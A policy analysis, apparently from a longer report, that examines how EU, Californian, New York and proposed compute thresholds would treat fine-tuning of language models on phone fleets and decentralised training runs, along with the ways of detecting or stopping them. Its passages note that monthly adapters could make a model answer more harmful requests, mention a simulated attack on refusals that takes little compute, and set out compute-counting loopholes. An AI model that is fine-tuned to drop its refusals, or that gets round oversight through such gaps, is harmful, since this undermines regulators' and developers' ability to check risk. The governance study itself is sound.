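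Two examples help to compare the rules. In the first, a phone maker ships its own 3-billion-parameter language model on its handsets. Every month it trains a shared adapter further on its users' phones and sends everyone the new version. In the second, an outside developer does the same through its own app, using an open-weight model of the same size.

Suppose the base model took 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is typical for its size. As in the earlier estimate for a small adapter, each month's fine-tuning uses 6,500 phones per round and 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP in total, or about 0.9% of the compute used to train the base model.

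### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The base model in both examples is above that line. Gboard's word-prediction models are far below it, and they would probably fall outside the definition anyway because they do only one thing. For example, the Commission doesn't consider a model general-purpose if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech.

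A provider has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from the amount of computation.

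The phone maker's model falls between the two thresholds. If a monthly adapter made the model answer more harmful requests, the company would have to keep its documentation up to date, but this part of the Act wouldn't require it to run adversarial tests that could reveal the change.

The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk without relying on the 10^25 figure, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It would struggle to justify doing so for a 3-billion-parameter model, even one on hundreds of millions of phones, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

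### Computation on phones counts

Nothing in the Commission's counting method depends on where the hardware is. A provider may estimate its training computation as

number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average share of that speed in use

The chips can be "GPUs or other hardware units", and a provider with several types uses a weighted average of their speeds. A provider that makes a model by averaging sets of weights must include the computation used to produce them. An aggregation server averages weights in every round, so the computation used for training on the phones should count.

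The compute for the phone maker's monthly updates also counts toward one running total, because the Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as development of the same model, even after release. The provider has to keep monitoring that total. At least on paper, this closes the gap that counting only pre-training would leave. But at one adapter a month, the phone maker would need about 450 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

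Some details of the count are unclear or favour the operator:

- The Commission lets providers leave out the recomputation of activations, so only about two-thirds of a phone's arithmetic has to count.
- Updates that arrive too late don't change the model, so an operator could argue that the work behind them doesn't count.
- The Act counts floating-point operations, and the Commission treats all levels of precision equally. An operator whose phones multiply whole numbers on an NPU might argue that those operations are outside the definition.
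- If a large model helped to teach the phone model, the computation that trained the large model doesn't count. The computation it used to write training text does, unless the text is publicly available.

Providers can be off by up to 30% in their estimate, so these details matter only close to a threshold.

Operators can estimate training compute without seeing anyone's data. For many language models, the Commission accepts the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens. Even with secure aggregation, an operator can get the total token count from the phones' combined counts, or cap it in the training plan.

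### When an outside developer becomes a provider

The outside developer has no provider duties at first, because it didn't make the open model. The Commission considers it the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The working test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. This test applies only to outsiders. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the original provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model.

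In the example, a third of the base model's training compute is 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and training one month's adapter uses less than 3% of that. The developer would pass the threshold after about three years if compute is added up across months, but never if each month counts as a separate modification.

The guidelines don't settle which reading is right. They refer to the computation used for "the modification", in the singular, and the instruction to track a running total is for providers. A series of adapters that each build on the previous month's version looks like one long modification. A developer that starts again from the original base model each month has a better case that each adapter is a separate modification. Several companies could also modify the model one after another, each staying below the one-third threshold.

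If the developer doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation trained the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer would reach that amount after about a year and a half. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25, but models of that size don't fit on phones.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same additional text takes more computation on a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning is meant to stay outside the provider duties.

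The test is weak because harm doesn't require much computation. An attack on refusals like the one Ye and colleagues simulated would use far less than a third of the computation that went into any model's original training.

A developer that fine-tunes someone else's model and exceeds the compute threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used. It would struggle to write the required public summary of the training content, because it would never have seen the messages and could describe little beyond their source and type.

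A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. When many people or organisations build a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. In a fleet, the coordinator is the operator, so the phones' owners are not providers in either example. Offering a model inside a mobile app counts as placing it on the market, and the rules apply wherever the company is based.

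As an exception, if the model's original maker has clearly excluded the EU market, the company that builds the model into an app for that market becomes the model's provider. This could make the outside developer responsible for the whole model from the start.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so arithmetic on NPUs clearly counts. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. The phone maker's monthly adapters would therefore add up here too, but would take about 4,600 years to reach the threshold.

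Training a phone-sized open model also takes so much less than 10^26 operations that the law wouldn't apply to the outside developer, even if the original maker's computation counted towards the developer's total.

SB 53 regulates the model's developer. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the main duties, which include publishing a safety framework, issuing a report before offering a new model, and reporting critical safety incidents to the state. Some duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, a threshold most large phone makers would meet. The law targets catastrophic risk, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

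New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a threshold of 10^26 operations, and both examples fall far below it. When RAISE was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum described its liability standard as narrower than California's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

### Rules about the size of a cluster

US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, used both kinds of limit. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order also set a reporting threshold for computer clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives as more than 10^20 operations per second together with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second.

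The order's speed threshold for clusters equals the combined rated peak of about 100,000 H100s. On paper, about 7 million phones with the newer NPU that Zheng and colleagues tested would match it. But a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second is 5,000 times slower than the links in the order, which also defined a cluster as machines in a single data center. The operator of a phone fleet of any size would therefore not have had to report it under this threshold.

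Scher and colleagues made the strictest proposal in 2025, an international agreement to limit AI training. According to Rahman's summary in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), countries would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23, and would monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

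Under this proposal, regulators would monitor the base model's original training in both examples, but the compute used to train one month's adapter would fall below the monitored range. If regulators added the months together, the fine-tuning would reach the threshold for the ban after about four and a half years.

The cluster limit would again not cover the phones. A thousand of them have about the same total rated speed as 16 H100s, but they are in a thousand different homes. The aggregation server is the only computer that handles every update, and it does very little arithmetic. Apart from any work for secure aggregation, adding up 6,500 adapters of 1.9 million numbers each takes about 12 billion additions, which is fewer operations than one phone performs to train on a single token.

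Rahman recommends registering clusters by chip memory as well as speed. That would make it harder to split a training run among small groups of data-center chips. A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory would presumably be far below any such limit.

The table shows how long one adapter a month would take to reach each limit if every month's computation counted:

| Limit | Who it applies to | Time to reach it |
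|---|---|---|
| EU: a third of 10^23 FLOP, if the original figure is unknown | Outside developer | 1½ years |
| EU: a third of the original model's training | Outside developer | 3 years |
| Scher and colleagues: 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning | Both | 4½ years |
| EU: 10^25 FLOP in total | Phone maker | 450 years |
| California and New York: 10^26 operations in total | Both | 4,600 years |
| Former US order: 10^20 operations per second in one cluster | Both | Never |
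| Scher and colleagues: 16 H100s in one cluster | Both | Never |

A much larger fleet would change the first five rows. If a million phones could train one model together all night without wasting work, the outside developer would use more than a third of the original training compute within two nights. If it counted that compute honestly, it would then have to comply as a provider.

### Data-protection law applies from the first phone

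Privacy law has no compute threshold. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an organisation processes information about an identifiable person, and the messages on someone's phone qualify. The operator decides what the phones train on and why, so it is normally responsible for the training even if the messages never leave the phone.

The operator therefore needs a legal basis. For private messages this will usually mean consent, which must be specific, informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A separate EU rule generally requires consent before a company reads data stored on someone's device, unless reading it is necessary for a service the person asked for. The phone maker and the outside developer have the same duties. Apple's policy of using only phones whose owners have opted in fits these rules better than a setting that is on by default.

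The updates may also be personal data, depending on what someone could learn from them. Suliman and Leith recovered typed words from individual updates, so an update that the server can read and link to a phone is probably personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warned in a 2025 paper on federated learning that updates can reveal information about the training data. Keeping the original messages on the device doesn't by itself make the updates anonymous.

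The case for anonymity is stronger with secure aggregation and differential privacy, because a noisy sum of 6,500 updates is hard to link to anyone. A smaller ε makes that claim easier to defend. With Google's enclave design, the operator is processing personal data on its servers even if no employee can read it.

A person who withdraws consent can stop their phone from taking part in future rounds, but their past contributions are harder to remove. Under secure aggregation the server never saw the person's update, so it can't subtract that update from the adapter. The operator would have to retrain the adapter or show that it no longer contains personal data.

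The AI Act exempts providers of open models from some documentation duties as long as they don't charge for the model. The Commission treats a requirement to hand over personal data as a form of payment, except when the data is used only for security. If people had to let their phones train an open model in order to use it, its provider would probably lose the exemption.

### Enforcement in late 2026

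The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). National data-protection authorities have been able to impose GDPR fines of up to 4% of turnover or €20 million since 2018.

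Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply. Because a provider's later updates count as part of the same model, a phone maker could keep sending out monthly adapters for such a model until then without having to comply fully.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about recent safety incidents. There is no public sign that any of these requests concerned training on users' phones.

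A phone maker that builds an assistant on its own model may face closer supervision than an outside developer. Under an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July, the AI Office alone supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the office can carry out inspections and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations.

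In California, the Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Regulators in both places still rely on developers' own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them. Uuk reports that civil-society groups wrote an open letter in November asking EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such claims.

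The thresholds may change. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute thresholds among the year's priorities. Some researchers have recommended raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which would put models small enough for a phone even further below it.

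## Who could run a fleet, and where it could be seen or stopped

Even if a fleet stays below every compute threshold, its operator needs more than the phones. The operator also needs an aggregation server, a way to send out models and training software, and permission to run that software for hours while the phones charge. Some operators already have all of these, but others would have to get them from companies that could refuse.

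### The owner of the operating system

Apple and Google have the most complete access. They own iOS and Android, their servers already exchange data with phones worldwide, and their system updates can deliver a new model or training program. Each company also sets the background limits on its own system, such as those that keep ordinary iPhone apps from training overnight, and could exempt its own software. Both already run federated systems, so they would mainly need to add a larger model and get phone owners' consent. A phone maker that adapts Android for its own handsets has similar power over those handsets.

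Such an operator doesn't need an app store to reach its users, so security researchers are the ones more likely to notice the training. A phone installs a system update only if it carries the vendor's digital signature, so the vendor could hardly deny having sent it. Researchers can unpack the update and search it for training software. They would then know that the phones can train, but not how many do.

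Owners would notice little if their phones trained on a charger at night. An iPhone would only get warm and use less than a cent's worth of electricity, whereas on battery power it would lose more than a quarter of its charge every hour. A small adapter of about 4 megabytes would hardly show up in the phone's data use. Retraining every weight of a 500-million-parameter model would be easier to spot, because the phone would transfer about 1 gigabyte in each direction per round.

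The company is the hardest operator for outsiders to observe but among the easiest to hold responsible. Its own engineers know the most, since they write the training plans and run the server. If one of them told a regulator about the fleet, the regulator would know exactly whom to contact. The company would be large, with offices and revenue, and a regulator with the legal power could demand its records or order it to stop.

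### An app maker

A messaging or keyboard app can have hundreds of millions of users and a lot of their text. But the operating system restricts each app to its own data and whatever else the owner lets it read, and limits how long the app can run in the background. The app maker has to run its own aggregation server and, unless the phone comes with a model that apps may train, get a base model onto each phone. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter, is a download of about 1.5 gigabytes.

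Apple and Google review apps before listing them in their stores, and can remove them later. A reviewer can look for training software in the app, although the server normally sends the plan for what to train on after the review. Removing an app stops new downloads but usually leaves the copies that people have already installed. Because Apple and Google also own the operating systems, they can disable the app or tighten the limits on background activity in the next update, so they could stop almost any other operator's fleet on phones that run them.

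It isn't clear how the app stores would treat an app that trained all night, but both already list at least one that uses people's phones to do work for others. The Paypers' *Phase launches Layer 1 blockchain mainnet for AI agents* describes a network whose app routes AI agents' web requests through the connections of people's phones and pays the owners in the network's own cryptocurrency. The company also planned to run open-weight models on members' devices from November 2026, which would be inference rather than training.

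### Volunteers and paid participants

People join a volunteer network on purpose, so its operator doesn't need to own an operating system or a popular app. The operator does have to give them a reason to join, such as a good cause or a payment, and check their work, since anyone can sign up. The network also usually lacks the private text that makes a phone maker's fleet useful.

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move for drug research, is the largest precedent. At its peak in 2020 it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). About 1.5 million iPhones training at their sustained speed would match that rate. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

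Kryś and colleagues count 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors behind that peak, and estimate that the graphics processors did about 94% of the work. On those figures, the average graphics processor did about as much as 270 ordinary ones, so the number of devices in a network is a poor guide to its computing power. Kryś and colleagues also warn against treating the total as AI training capacity, because the workloads differ. Volunteers' computers can simulate different pieces of a protein's movement largely independently, whereas copies of a model in training must be merged repeatedly.

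Phone networks are much smaller so far. *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* (Comben, 2026) reports that the company Acurast claims more than 335,000 phones, of which about 40,000 (12%) are fully active on an average day. The phones run jobs such as web scraping and AI inference, and Comben doesn't list training among them. Acurast's co-founder says the active phones match about 2,340 high-end servers. For training, 40,000 phones at the iPhone's speed would match only about 160 H100s, which fit into 20 eight-chip servers.

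### Covenant-72B and the machines behind it

Networks that do train language models mostly use data-center chips. The best-documented large example trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Participants trained it from scratch over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone could join without approval, but the project expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, which are newer and faster Nvidia chips than the H100.

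Each participant held a full copy of the model and trained it for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. It then uploaded only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096 numbers, and stored each in two bits, which made the uploads more than 146 times smaller. It saved the changes it had left out and added most of their value to the next upload. The exchange took about 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent about 94% of the time training.

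A program called the validator decided whose work counted. It applied a participant's changes to the model and measured whether the model's loss on a small sample of text fell. To catch people who copied somebody else's upload, it also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. At most 20 participants contributed to a round, and the average was 16.9. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

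Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 70B scored 84.3% and Covenant-72B scored 80.6%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B used only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

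In one round, a Covenant participant with eight B200s did about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, as much as 2,700 iPhones would do in the same 20 minutes. The average group of 16.9 participants matched about 46,000 iPhones. A phone maker could easily find that many phones, but none of them would have room for the whole model, as each Covenant participant did. The model takes up 36 gigabytes even in four bits, and an iPhone app can use about 6 gigabytes of memory.

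Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest of its kind. A competing company, 0G Labs (2026), says in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters eight months earlier. It also says it has started training the model again in public and will release the weights when it finishes.

Other projects use weaker machines. The Pluralis project trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of graphics processors, some of them in gaming computers, according to *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of decentralised training. In earlier runs, Pluralis split its models between machines so that no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Gaming computers are still much closer to data-center hardware than phones are, because they have steady power, strong cooling and faster chips.

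### Someone using phones without consent

Someone could also try to train on phones without their owners' consent, by breaking into them or hiding the training inside an app with another purpose. This operator is in the weakest position, because it has to get around the operating system's limits on background work and then keep a heavy job running for hours on a device that warms up and drains its battery. Every phone also has to contact a server, and investigators could look for that traffic.

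Security companies routinely search for unwanted software and publish what they find. The system vendor can then fix the flaw that let the software in, app stores can remove the app, and police can seize the server or ask the company hosting it to shut it down. They can all act without a compute threshold, because breaking into people's devices is already a crime in most countries.

The motive is also weak. A night's training on one phone is worth about 9 cents at the price of rented H100s, and someone who can already read the messages on a phone could steal them instead of training on them. The more likely offender is a company with a legitimate app that trains on people's phones without clearly telling them. Security researchers are well placed to discover this, and data-protection authorities are the natural regulators.

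### What it would take to shut a run down

Kryś and colleagues separate distributed training by one organisation, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from decentralised training by a community. An example of the second is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with computers around the world. Governments would face different problems with each. A company that links its own data centers is still a known company, and it mostly wants to get around limits on the electricity available at one site. But the same methods could help a developer split a training run among cloud companies so that each sees only part of it. Kryś and colleagues expect such a run to be hard to detect unless the cloud companies share information. They also find that work on checking customers' identities and monitoring workloads is moving too slowly.

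Kryś and colleagues are concerned that decentralised training could be hard to shut down. People can copy an open-weight model freely, but running it for large numbers of users still takes specialised computers, mostly in data centres, where a government can intervene. A network whose members coordinate directly could remove that option too, because the others would carry on if some were shut down. Kryś and colleagues note that no training system was fully decentralised by 2025, although some developers want to build one.

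A network can remain centralised because a single server combines the updates or because an organisation decides what each machine does. A federated fleet is centralised in both ways, so no further training rounds can run if the operator or the company hosting the aggregation server shuts that server down.

Covenant-72B had no such server, because each participant downloaded the selected changes and merged them itself. It still relied on the validator, on storage from the internet company Cloudflare, and on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that coordinated the participants. An outage at any of these would have interrupted the run, at least until the project found a replacement. The run was also easy to observe, because Lidin and colleagues could count the participants from Bittensor's public records and the project published its intermediate models.

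Payment may be another point of control. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor and accused a co-founder of having far more power over it than the network's public image suggested. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, the company said its parts of the network had lost their payments and it had lost its moderation rights. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation. If the accusation is true, one person could put heavy pressure on a supposedly decentralised project by cutting off its rewards.

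Each phone keeps the last adapter it received, even after the training server goes offline. The operator can delete the adapter with an update to its app, and the owner of the operating system can disable the app, but neither can remove copies that people have saved elsewhere. A regulator that wants to withdraw a harmful adapter therefore has to order both an end to the training rounds and an update that removes the adapter.

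Existing monitoring tools are unlikely to reveal a fleet before that point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud companies' billing and usage records as ready for use, but those records cover only the computers they rent out. The paper also reports that software can recognise AI training in a cooperative cloud with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. An aggregation server shows few of those signs because it does little arithmetic.

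### Countermeasures for data-center chips, applied to phones

Rahman finds that developers could exceed the training limits in existing and proposed rules by spreading a run over many sites, each too small to register. The countermeasures he recommends are meant for data-center chips, and he doesn't discuss phones. The first three columns below give his ratings of how well each measure would work, and the last is an inference from how a fleet operates:

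| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Against a fleet of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Fails |
| Registration above 1,280 GB of chip memory | Medium | Medium | Fails |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Works if a rule applies |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Works at the operator's premises |

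A registry would record who owns each AI chip and, in stronger versions, where the chip is. Rahman argues that it is especially effective against scattered training, which wastes some computation and so needs more chips than a single cluster would. But a phone fleet uses chips that people have already bought for other reasons. Registering them would mean tracking the owners of billions of phones, which is the kind of intrusion Sastry and colleagues wanted to avoid. It would still not show which phones were training.

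Controls built into chips wouldn't fill the gap soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that hardware for enforcing rules would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Phones already have a comparable control in software, since the system vendor can limit what apps may run. The vendor can use it against an app maker or an intruder, but it offers no protection when the vendor runs the fleet.

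The memory limit would require registration of any cluster with as much memory as 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, even if its chips were slow. Each of Covenant's participants would have had to register under either the memory or the speed measure, because eight B200s have about 1,500 gigabytes of memory and the rated speed of about 18 H100s. Reaching the memory limit would take 107 phones with 12 gigabytes each, and they would be in 107 different homes. A regulator could add up the memory of all the phones that one company's software reaches, but then every large phone maker would have to register, whether or not it trained anything.

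Whistleblower rewards work better against a phone fleet, but for a different reason than the one Rahman gives. Rahman expects scattered training to need many people to buy, install and repair equipment, any of whom could report it. In a phone fleet, the owners do that work without knowing much about the training, and a small team of engineers could run the rest. But those engineers know the training plans, the size of the cohorts and the total number of tokens, and could report them.

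The US programme that Rahman takes as a model rewards people who report financial crimes with 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. A similar reward for reporting a fleet would require a violation that carries a penalty. A phone maker breaks no compute rule by training monthly adapters that stay far below the EU's and California's thresholds. An employee could still report that the company had trained on people's messages without consent, or that it had lied to a regulator about its computation.

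Inspectors can investigate a fleet without visiting millions of homes. Rahman points out that finding a single site can expose the rest of a scattered operation, and any participating phone can expose a fleet in the same way. Inspectors can buy a phone in a shop or borrow one from a volunteer. On it they would find the training software, the current adapter and the server's address, and they would get the remaining information from the operator's records. The United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year at each other's nuclear sites between 2011 and 2022, so governments have experience with short-notice inspections, though only at a few known sites.

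Rahman also recommends tracking spending, since large purchases of AI chips can be traced. This doesn't work for a fleet, whose operator buys almost no hardware. The operator must pay for servers, and a volunteer network may also have to pay its participants, but these sums would be too small to stand out in a large company's accounts.

### Does this kind of training weaken compute governance?

Some researchers think compute governance will become much harder as training spreads out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the most sceptical position, held by a critic named Mueller. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling computer networks in general, which he considers at best unrealistic. Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that if small developers can train over the internet, rules that rely on large data centers can affect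 only models too large for those developers to train.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for the largest runs overall. They were still about 1,000 times smaller at the end of 2025, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue, because it expects decentralised projects to run short of computers before they run out of ways to reduce communication, so it thinks decentralised runs are unlikely to catch up this decade.

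Kryś and colleagues also expect other policy tools to keep working. The new methods let developers use chips that are far apart but don't reduce the number of chips a model needs, so export controls, which limit who can buy advanced chips, still matter. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* similarly plays down the policy risk, noting that chips normally exchange updates several times per second during training, which makes them hard to spread out.

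The evidence so far supports the calmer view for the largest models. Covenant-72B, which Fair Observer presents as proof that training no longer needs a billion-dollar facility, was trained outside any single company's data center. But its participants used some of the most advanced chips on the market, the kind that export controls and registries cover. The run shows that a registry has to include owners of a single server, but it doesn't show that governments can no longer count chips.

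Measures that count chips don't cover phones, so compute governance has fewer tools against a fleet than against a network like Covenant's. A government could still act through the system vendor, the app store, the aggregation server or the company that runs the server. App makers and volunteer networks that use phones need the cooperation of Apple or Google, so a government could reach most of them through those two companies. If Apple or Google ran the fleet itself, the government would have far fewer options and would probably need an insider's report or a legal duty to disclose the training.

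The memory limit that keeps large models off phones might also weaken. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* describes a method in which each computer trains one section of a model on its own task, so none needs the whole model. In a simulation, the method worked about as well with 86% of the updates arriving on time as with all of them, but clearly worse once the share fell below about 60%. Google's phones got 75% of their updates accepted in one group, between those two levels. But the BlockTrain tests used small models and data-center chips, and the method is far from proven for training a large model on phones.

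BlockTrain allows either a central server or a group of participating computers to combine the updates for each section. If a fleet used a server, shutting that server down would still stop the fleet. If the phones combined the updates among themselves, a regulator would have to act through the software on each phone, and therefore through the company that controls its operating system.
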